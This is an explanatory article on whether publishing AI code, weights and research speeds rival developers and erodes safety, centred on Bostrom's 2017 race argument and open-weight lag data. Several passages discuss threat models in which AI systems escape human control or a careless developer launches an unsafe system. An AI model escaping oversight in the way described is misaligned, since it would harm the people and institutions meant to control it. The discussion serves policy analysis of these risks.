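# Openness and the AI race: does publishing code and research crowd out safety?

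## What does openness in AI development mean, and how did the worry about it begin?

Openness in AI development means publishing information about AI systems and the work that goes into them. A developer can publish its code, experimental results or trained models. It can also disclose only what its systems can do or what it plans to build next. Academic science and much of the software industry rely on publication, but the practice has been disputed in AI since 2015. Critics fear that published work helps rival developers catch up with one another, and that developers in a close race cannot spare the time that safety takes. Defenders answer that secrecy is worse, because it excludes people who might find faults in a system and leaves a very powerful technology with whoever builds it first.

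### What a developer can publish

A laboratory can be open in one respect and closed in another. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the paper that gave the worry its best-known form, Nick Bostrom treated openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. He observed that even the most open companies of the time could have been more open, for example by putting always-on webcams and microphones in the lab so that outsiders could listen in.

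The most familiar form of openness is sharing source code. By the mid-2010s Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had each released platforms for building machine-learning systems under open-source licences, which let anyone use and change the code. Their researchers also presented new methods at conferences and posted papers online, sometimes with the code. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that a neural network's results can be hard to reproduce from the published description alone, because so much depends on how its settings are tuned and on the machines that run it.

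Developers seldom publish their data, the text or images from which a system learns. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes one exception, a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the data along with the rest of the system. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an answer. DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model because the Chinese company released its weights in January 2025, which let anyone with suitable hardware download and run it.

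A developer can also practise capability disclosure, which means revealing what its systems can do, or how fast it is progressing, without revealing how it builds them. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November 2026 a mathematician at the American company Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, using an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. Rivals could learn from the proof how strong the model was, but not how to make one.

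Safety methods are techniques for making a system behave as its designers intend or making it hard to misuse. Researchers have published several ways to stop people from retraining an open-weight model for harmful ends, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that OpenAI used some of these techniques in its own open-weight models. As an example of openness about goals and plans, they cite twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Krakovna classed goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of ethics boards as strategic information, and papers, data and code as technical information.

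### Why open weights are less than open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term implies more than releasing the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must describe any training data they cannot lawfully share, but need not release it. The licence must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

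Few well-known models come close to meeting the definition. Meta's Llama models carry restrictive licences and include the code for running the models but not for training them, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe that the definition requires.

The distinction matters for competition because a rival that downloads a model's weights gets a finished product but only part of the method behind it. Anyone with the weights can run the model, probe it and retrain it for a new purpose, and the original developer cannot recall the copies. But the Open Source Initiative has argued that outsiders cannot replicate the model's development without the training code or the intermediate snapshots that developers save during training.

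Closed models also differ in how much access they allow. Bengio and colleagues list Google's Flamingo, which outsiders cannot use at all, and the image generator Midjourney, which they can use only through its own interface. Programmers can build Claude 4 into other software by sending it requests, and OpenAI lets customers adjust GPT-5 to their needs. Users do not get the weights in any of these cases.

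### Races, leads and safety costs

A race between developers is a contest in which finishing first is worth so much that they may trade safety for speed. The lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival, in capability or in time. A safety cost is the delay or loss of performance a developer incurs by adopting a safety measure.

In practice, safety and security measures can delay AI systems or make them less capable. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, to allow for more security on a recent system, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Filtering the training data can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, according to Bengio and colleagues, but it may remove useful abilities along with the dangerous ones.

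Suppose one developer leads by six months and wants four months for testing. It can test and still finish first. If its rival narrows the gap to two months, the developer that stops to test will finish second unless the rival also stops to test. The worry about openness is that publication narrows the gap. This worry applies only to safety measures that put a developer at a disadvantage, since even a hard-pressed developer has no reason to drop a measure that doesn't.

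### OpenAI and its first critics

In the mid-2010s, companies had a selfish reason to publish, since it helped them recruit. Bostrom observed that able young researchers wanted to make a name among their peers and preferred employers who let them present their work.

In public, OpenAI's founders were idealistic about openness, but the plan to share the technology was also a plan to develop it before Google did. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, which became public in a lawsuit between the two men.

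OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and said it would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). Fortune (2015) remarked that existing companies often shared their research too, but that commercial interests ultimately steered it.

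The journalist Steven Levy asked the founders whether a "Dr. Evil" would also use their work. Altman replied that most people are good and can together contain the few who are not, and that many AI systems would restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single system vastly more powerful than everything else, with nothing to counteract it. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, Musk held that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have powers that others lacked.

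Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander published a long rebuttal on Slate Star Codex, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were wrong to focus on a "Dr. Evil" who would misuse AI, because that fear assumes an AI that somebody can use. Alexander imagined a race between "Dr. Good", who tests his system until he is confident it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because he skips the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an unfair advantage. If Dr. Good publishes as he goes, he loses that advantage and the most careless person sets the pace for everyone, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

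This argument rests on two assumptions, both of which Alexander stated. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI jumps from animal-level to far more than human intelligence within weeks or months, leaving no time for many comparable systems to develop and check one another. The second is that the control problem, designing AI systems that do what their designers intend, is difficult. He conceded that if progress were slow and machines were easy to control, openness would keep a sole owner from gathering too much power, as its defenders wanted. But he thought a monopoly was far less bad than extinction, and he pointed out that governments had restrained large companies before. The founders' chief concern was what Bostrom calls the political problem, ensuring that the people whom AI makes powerful use it for the common good.

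The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, summarised its argument for his colleagues and concluded that it would make sense to "start being less open" as the field got closer to building AI. The public announcement had not included this conclusion. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". The exchange appears in OpenAI (2024), a post the company published to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had reason to select emails that suited it. Even so, the emails show that the founders had considered secrecy less than a month after promising to publish.

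In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) defended openness on grounds that Altman and Musk had not used. He rejected the hard takeoff, arguing that human-level AI would at first need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and that a system would take time to gain knowledge because it must interact with the world. Large secret projects would therefore be hard to hide, and governments could stop them if the public demanded it. He expected a few large systems rather than many equal ones, and thought their owners could use them to manipulate the public through ordinary conversation. He wanted transparency so that people could see this happening and resist it. Alexander's story stipulates that its hero, Dr. Good, is good, but Hibbard asked how anyone could know that if Dr. Good works in secret.

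By August 2016 Krakovna was looking for a compromise between complete secrecy and complete openness. She thought complete secrecy was bad because it could let one organisation decide the values of a very powerful system, and complete openness was bad because anyone with enough computing power could run published code that its makers had not yet tested. She favoured sharing papers and data freely, because research depends on them and it is hard to reconstruct a working program from them. For code, she suggested that a developer could publish the part that specifies what the system pursues, so that the public could judge the goal, and withhold the part that makes the system good at pursuing it. This idea suits a system whose goal is written in readable code better than it suits a present-day language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights. Krakovna also admitted that nobody could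 easily verify what a company was sharing, and she proposed that the leading companies agree on guidelines.

Alexander's essay focuses mostly on a careless developer who copies a careful one. Another essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, put more weight on how competition affects the careful developer, which could make openness harmful even if no reckless person used the published work. It argued that OpenAI, by becoming a credible rival to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it already was. It also argued that by sharing results, OpenAI was making it easier for more rivals to appear, some of them perhaps less committed to safety.

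### From open research to closed models

OpenAI became less open over time. It released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights, then released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and did not release the weights of GPT-3 (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Much of the industry followed. The stated reason was safety, though Björkegren notes that other observers saw the secrecy begin just as the models became commercially valuable. Meta became more open. It had meant to share the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, but someone leaked them in 2023, and a few months later Meta offered Llama 2 for open download.

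Alexander has since withdrawn part of his case. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he explains that he and other early critics did not yet know how much computing power AI would need. They imagined that algorithms could leak and turn anyone who had them into a leading laboratory. He now says that people who download open weights can use a model but not improve it. That is slightly too strong, given how many modified versions of Llama appeared, but adapting a model falls far short of training a better one. Hibbard's guess about computing resources has held up better than Alexander's scenario of Dr. Amoral with a download and a supercomputer.

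In late 2026 the strongest models are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared public models on 3 December and found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in front. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. These figures cover only public models. Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to the more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills, and staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. The gap between the best existing model and the best downloadable one is therefore more than three months, but outsiders cannot measure how much more.

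## What did Bostrom argue in 2017?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote what was, as far as he knew, the first academic treatment of the worry about openness. He released the paper as a technical report in 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in May 2017. He asked how a little more openness would change the long-term effects of AI. Unless he said otherwise, "openness" meant that developers release all their relevant code promptly and continuously, and publish freely about their algorithms and ideas.

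Bostrom judged the long-term effects of openness by their impact on the control problem and the political problem. A policy could help with one and hurt the other. For example, openness might ease the political problem but make the control problem worse.

### Three ways openness could matter

Bostrom thought AI development would probably speed up if a single laboratory chose to give its research away, since other researchers could build on the work and would waste less effort duplicating it. He was less sure that a law or custom pushing every developer to publish would have the same effect. Companies invest in research partly because they expect to profit from ideas that competitors cannot copy, so such a rule could reduce investment and slow the field down.

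If AI arrived sooner, people would have less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom expected safety research to be fairly open anyway, so more openness would help the rest of the field more and leave safety further behind. But an early superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might prevent other disasters, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He gave these considerations little weight because he did not expect a small increase in openness to change the pace of AI much.

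Bostrom gave much more weight to the effect on competition. Developers differ in their algorithms, code, computing power and data. If they all publish their algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data. He therefore expected more developers to reach the front, and the final stages of the race to be closer.

Openness may also bring more people into contact with the most advanced systems. Outside researchers might judge a system's safety with less bias than its builders, and governments could plan better if they knew what was coming. Bostrom counted these as real benefits, but he noted that to plan, a government needs to know what a laboratory's systems can do and what the laboratory intends to build, and it can learn both without seeing any code.

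### Why a close race is dangerous

Bostrom did not number the steps of his argument, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Making a very powerful AI system safe may take extra work after the rest of the system is finished, or may make the system slower or less capable.
2. A developer can accept such a cost and still finish first only if its lead is large enough.
3. Publishing code and science shrinks leads and lets more developers reach the front.
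4. The more developers there are at the front, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.
5. Whoever builds advanced AI first may gain lasting influence over events, so careful developers who fall behind may be unable to put things right.
6. Therefore, openness about code and science in the final stages of the race makes it likelier that somebody will launch a dangerous system.

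Developers may need to pause because researchers may be unable to finish the safety work in advance. Part of the control mechanism might depend on the system's details, so nobody could invent or install it until the rest of the system was highly developed. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design, build and test once the AI is fully functional. In a tight race, a developer that stopped for six months might lose the lead to a less careful competitor.

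Bostrom also spoke about openness in January 2017 at a conference of AI researchers at Asilomar, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed. On his slides, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (2017), he guessed that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers published little, a few months ahead if they published a lot, and not ahead at all if they were maximally open. If those guesses are right, a secretive leader could easily spend six months on safety work and stay ahead, but an open one might lose its whole lead.

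His later description of the industry does not fit the guesses very well. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, wrote that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was a few months. By then the strongest models were closed. Either secrecy provides less of a lead than the couple of years he guessed, or the companies were still revealing enough for their rivals to stay close.

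A safety measure can also slow an AI down, even if it takes little time to install. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Its owner would need roughly a hundred times the computing power to match the unsafe one's output, and would need to keep that advantage for as long as the safe AI remained slower. Bostrom saw two options for a front-runner, both of which require more time than a developer with a rival close behind would have. The front-runner might use the slow version only until researchers found control methods that did not sacrifice speed. If no such methods existed, it could use its lead to bring about a worldwide arrangement that prevented others from launching faster and less safe systems.

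The number of developers near the front of the race matters even if nearly all of them are careful. Suppose each developer independently has a one-in-ten chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent with three developers and 88 per cent with twenty. In general, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *n* is the number of developers and *p* is each one's chance of going ahead. Bostrom gave no figures of this kind, and real developers do not decide independently. One reckless launch may push the others into the same choice, while an agreement could hold them all back. But he thought agreement also becomes harder as the number of competitors grows.

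Bostrom and two colleagues call this kind of problem the "unilateralist's curse". When any member of a group can act alone, the least cautious member in effect decides for everyone. That member may mean well but underestimate the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI development and adds that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first.

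Bostrom doubted Altman's hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Many systems might still escape human control or act against human interests. Openness could also weaken this check, because developers who start from the same published code may build systems with the same flaw.

### The facts the argument depends on

Bostrom's six months and his factor of a hundred were hypothetical, and on his slides he introduced both kinds of burden with the words "Suppose that". If safety turns out to be only a small burden on developers, a close race does little harm. Engineers can measure the burden of a given precaution, at least for present systems, and it may vary between precautions.

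Publication may also matter less than he feared. By his own account, computing power and data would remain sources of advantage, so a company with far more chips than its rivals might stay ahead even if it published everything. His argument is strongest when a leader is ahead because of ideas that others could quickly use.

Bostrom's argument requires that developers with a comfortable lead take more care than developers without one. A lead lets a company be careful, but its managers may prefer to use it to increase profits or get even further ahead. In that case, a smaller lead would reduce safety only slightly. Developers' beliefs about their rivals also matter, since a company that wrongly thinks it is in a close race may hurry for no reason.

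Finally, the danger depends on how much it matters who develops advanced AI first. In the hard takeoff that Alexander imagined, a careful developer who finishes three months later can do little. If AI advances gradually, that developer may still have time to warn others about a competitor's system or offer a safer one.

Even if Bostrom was right on all these points, openness might be worth having if outside researchers added more to safety than the closer race took away. He did not quantify either effect.

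### His verdict on each form of openness

Because a laboratory can be open in one respect and closed in another, Bostrom judged each form of openness separately.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's long-term verdict | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code and science | Potentially harmful as advanced AI approaches | A closer race makes it harder to pause or to accept weaker performance |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare better, but the race may become more dangerous |
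| Safety methods | Good, if little else leaks out with them | More developers learn how to control their systems |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Projects with widely shared goals gain support, and rivals may trust one another more |

Bostrom thought sharing data was much like sharing code and science, with the added problem of protecting users' privacy. But many data sets are useful mainly for one application, so rivals often learn little from them about how to build better AI.

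Capability disclosure was a harder case. It would let governments see when they might need to intervene, and it could lead people to invest more in safety when the danger was greatest. But in a simple mathematical model Bostrom had published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2016, knowledge of capabilities made the race more dangerous on average, even if it revealed nothing about how to build AI.

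Krakovna's early summary of the paper left out this difficulty. She wrote that Bostrom considered openness about strategic information, in which she included forecasts and timelines, likely to be beneficial in both the short and the long term. That fairly describes his view of openness about goals, but the abstract of the 2016 report already listed capabilities among the things whose disclosure could possibly tighten the race.

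### Whose interests count

Bostrom's overall conclusion about openness depends on whether one cares mainly about people alive now or equally about everyone who might ever live. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could cure diseases and greatly extend life, many people would die before they could benefit from it if it were delayed even briefly. Someone who gives priority to present people therefore has a reason to favour openness if it speeds up AI.

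That person may also prefer a close race because it makes it more likely that many people will share the benefits. Bostrom reasoned that a future civilisation might have such vast resources that a small share would give an individual most of what they could want. Getting a small share instead of nothing would then matter far more than getting a large share instead of a small one.

A delay of a few years matters little to someone who gives future generations equal weight. Reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, matters much more. Bostrom thought the closer race did harm by that standard because it made the control problem worse. He judged that its political effects were probably negative too, since a world with many independent powers might be unable to agree on how to contain dangerous technologies.

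In 2026 Bostrom returned to the interests of present people and modelled them in detail. Suppose that people now alive can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if someone launches it successfully. If *x* is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, launching raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. On this reckoning they should accept a risk of up to about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the assumed gain in lifespan, and would fall to about 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years.

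People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk, though some of them will die of ordinary causes in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the initial risk and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁, which he set at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months for an initial risk of 20 per cent and a little over nine years for an initial risk of 50 per cent.

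He then dropped the assumption that safety research proceeds at a constant pace. He expected it to go fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes possible but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then test the real system and perhaps use it to help them. In many of the scenarios he modelled, present people did best if developers moved quickly until that point and then paused for some months or a few years.

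This result changes the contrast Bostrom drew in 2017 between the two moral views. Concern for people now alive had seemed to favour a close race, but it now also gives a reason to want the leader to have some time to spare at the end. The two views still differ on how fast to approach superintelligence and how much risk to accept, but under both there is value in a short final pause, which a close race could prevent.

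Bostrom found it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its lead on such a pause. The pause would need no new regulator and would end by itself once a competitor caught up. He acknowledged that strong competition leaves less room for it. If American and Chinese projects were level when they were about to build dangerous systems, he thought both sides might instead agree to suspend large training runs temporarily, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres were idle.

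### What he recommended

Bostrom wrote in his 2017 paper that, from a near-term perspective, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable", because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He singled out military uses and social control as applications to watch. He did not argue for secrecy, and he called his analysis and conclusions tentative and preliminary. He feared that openness would do harm mainly near the end of the race, and he thought that work published long before then would probably have spread even if it had not been published.

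Bostrom recommended partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. On the slides he advised "openness for now" and preparing for a more closed period later. Leading groups that trusted one another would coordinate or pool their research. They would also develop the ability to withhold science and algorithms until it was safe to share them, and make credible commitments to share the benefits.

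A commitment to share could make the race less dangerous even if it didn't widen the lead. Developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to do well when someone else wins. In 2017 Bostrom suggested that rivals could own stock in one another, start joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) expanded the idea of shared ownership, proposing that people and governments around the world, including a host country's rivals, buy shares in the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). He conceded that the opportunities to invest at the time were "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, but he thought they might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent.

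Openness could itself serve as a commitment of this kind. If a developer publishes its work and cannot easily stop, its rivals have reason to expect a share of what it builds later. But that developer would also be unable to stop publishing when the race reached its most dangerous stage.

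## Does publishing let rivals catch up, and would secrecy stop them?

Bostrom's argument depends on publication shrinking the leader's advantage, and this has clearly happened at least once. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. But after OpenAI stopped publishing its methods, competitors still caught up, some within months. The advantage a leader loses by publishing depends on how soon its rivals would have learned the same things anyway.

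### Why companies pay for ideas they cannot keep

Economists call ideas non-rival, because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. Once somebody has found a better algorithm, society gains most in the short run if everyone can use it for free. But Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a firm earns only part of an idea's value if others can copy it, so it has less reason to look for new ones. Joseph Schumpeter had argued in 1942 that monopolies keep prices high in the meantime, but their profits can pay for later innovation. Bostrom's doubts about requiring every developer to publish rest on these arguments.

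But Bostrom also listed reasons to invest that would remain under such a rule. Copying takes time and effort, so an inventor has a head start even when nothing is secret. An inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore and profits from its own deposits, even if other mines copy the technique. An AI company with large data centres is in a similar position when it publishes a better way to use them. Companies also do research so that they can understand and apply other people's results, which is hard for a firm with no researchers of its own. Publishing also helps companies recruit, as Bostrom noted of those in the 2010s.

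Even voluntarily giving innovations away can, in theory, slow progress. Bostrom cites a 2003 growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, in which a philanthropist pays for innovations and gives them away. For some parameter values, private innovators cut their research by more than the philanthropist adds, and both growth and welfare fall. Bostrom considers this less likely when the free research is theoretical or improves methods of production than when it yields a product that competes directly with commercial ones.

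Open-weight models are products of that kind. Björkegren cites two studies which found that they cost 70 to 90 per cent less to use than closed models of equal ability. Such prices could take away the revenue that pays for closed companies' research, but so far those companies have kept growing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised sales had passed $65 billion by August 2026. That does not refute Saint-Paul, because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned, or spent on research, without free competitors. The effect of openness on the pace of the whole field remains uncertain, but its effect on leads over rivals is easier to study.

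### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several organisations measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that another Chinese company released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a further result on hacking, from October.

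| Measured by | Date | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General, many benchmarks | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

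Epoch AI's index uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed to compare models that never took the same tests. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 100 per cent, with a model scoring 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated *C*, *D* and *α* together from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An open-weight model's lag runs from the date when a closed model first had the same capability.

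CAISI uses a similar formula, so most of the disagreement must come from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public, found that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro got 97 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 92. On a private CAISI benchmark that involved rewriting programs in a different language, V4 Pro got 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 got 60.

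Developers can pick flattering benchmarks to report, and their models' training data may have included public test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The longer estimates are therefore probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

Lags measured this way also describe only the past. GLM-5.2 matched hacking results that closed models had reached four to seven months earlier, but AISI warned that this did not predict when an open-weight model would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's new model well below the latest closed ones. Release dates are another source of error because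 a closed company may use a model privately for months before selling it.

Some comparisons measure the gap in performance rather than in time. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), part of the university's annual AI Index, reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. Converting these percentages into months would require knowing how fast scores were rising, but they suggest that the gap widened while open-weight models improved a great deal.

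The leaders in all these comparisons kept their weights and most of their training methods secret. The lag therefore shows how quickly competitors catch up with a secretive leader, even with far fewer chips. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and American export controls have limited their access to the most powerful chips since 2022. If the leaders had published everything, they could have lost this entire lead, which was always a matter of months.

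The leading companies have an even smaller advantage over one another. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their capability scale. The best available model was improving by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is a little over four months of progress.

### What happened when DeepSeek published R1

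In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed what o1 could do but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar scores. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI may have used ten times as many for o1, though that figure is a guess.

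DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its training, but not the training data or training code. The main technique was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek also released smaller models, which it made by training other companies' open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 72 per cent. A version of Alibaba's Qwen less than a twentieth of R1's total size scored 62 per cent after this training, and the smallest version scored 34 per cent.

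Other people started building on R1 at once. Engineers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, began a public project to reconstruct the missing code and data. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer political questions that the original avoided. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an update that brought R1's performance close to that of newer closed models again (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

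Competitors also changed what they released. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Several other Chinese companies followed. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, though it may have had other motives. By July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They are less popular overall than that ranking suggests, because most Claude users, for example, do not go through OpenRouter.

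Some companies became less open. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, while releasing most of the others. Meta had been the main American advocate of open weights, but in April 2026 it offered its Muse Spark model only through its own service.

R1 made it easier for more developers to build reasoning models, as Bostrom would have predicted. But DeepSeek was a follower, and the developers ahead of it could read the paper too. The gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and widened again later in 2025. DeepSeek's publication seems to have brought other followers closer to each other without helping them keep up with the leaders.

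The case also shows that OpenAI gained little time by keeping o1's method secret, though four months may be too short an estimate because R1 was less useful in practice than its scores implied. Cloutier and colleagues even claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and they regard the Chinese models of mid-2026 as the first that could do many of the paid tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

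### Are leads made of algorithms or chips?

Bostrom recognised that a company that leads because of its chips can publish its algorithms and stay ahead. But algorithms seem to account for much of recent progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

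Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability about sixfold every year. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms are six months out of date needs √6, or about 2.4, times as much computing power to train an equally good model. A developer with the latest algorithms but a tenth of the leader's computing power would have to wait about fifteen months (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years) for better algorithms to let it match what the leader can train today. These figures are averages, and progress is uneven. Reasoning models, for example, brought a much larger gain than most new methods do.

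Tenfold differences in computing are common. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI concluded that computing power matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficient methods probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage.

This can be reconciled with Kaplan's account, because AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, which help them find better algorithms. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. When a leader publishes an algorithm, its poorer rivals get the results of experiments that they could not have afforded, but they still have to work out how to use the algorithm. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can read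 everything that other companies publish.

Some published algorithms may help the leader most. The transformer, for instance, saves proportionately more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, so the companies with the most chips gained the most from it. But a rival with as many chips can use a published method as well as its inventor can. Publishing therefore threatens a lead most when companies have similar resources, as the top American ones do. This threat may be growing, because Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from "post-training", the techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. Computing power for the initial training still matters, however.

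Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could use what it knows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic is well placed to judge what a competitor could learn from that evidence, though companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their methods private.

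### How methods spread without publication

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. People have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and from universities to the large laboratories. These moves probably do not help poorer companies much overall, since the richest employers can pay the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But when rich companies hire from one another, it tends to even out what they know. Algorithms are particularly hard to keep secret when researchers move, because a person can often explain the main idea in a conversation.

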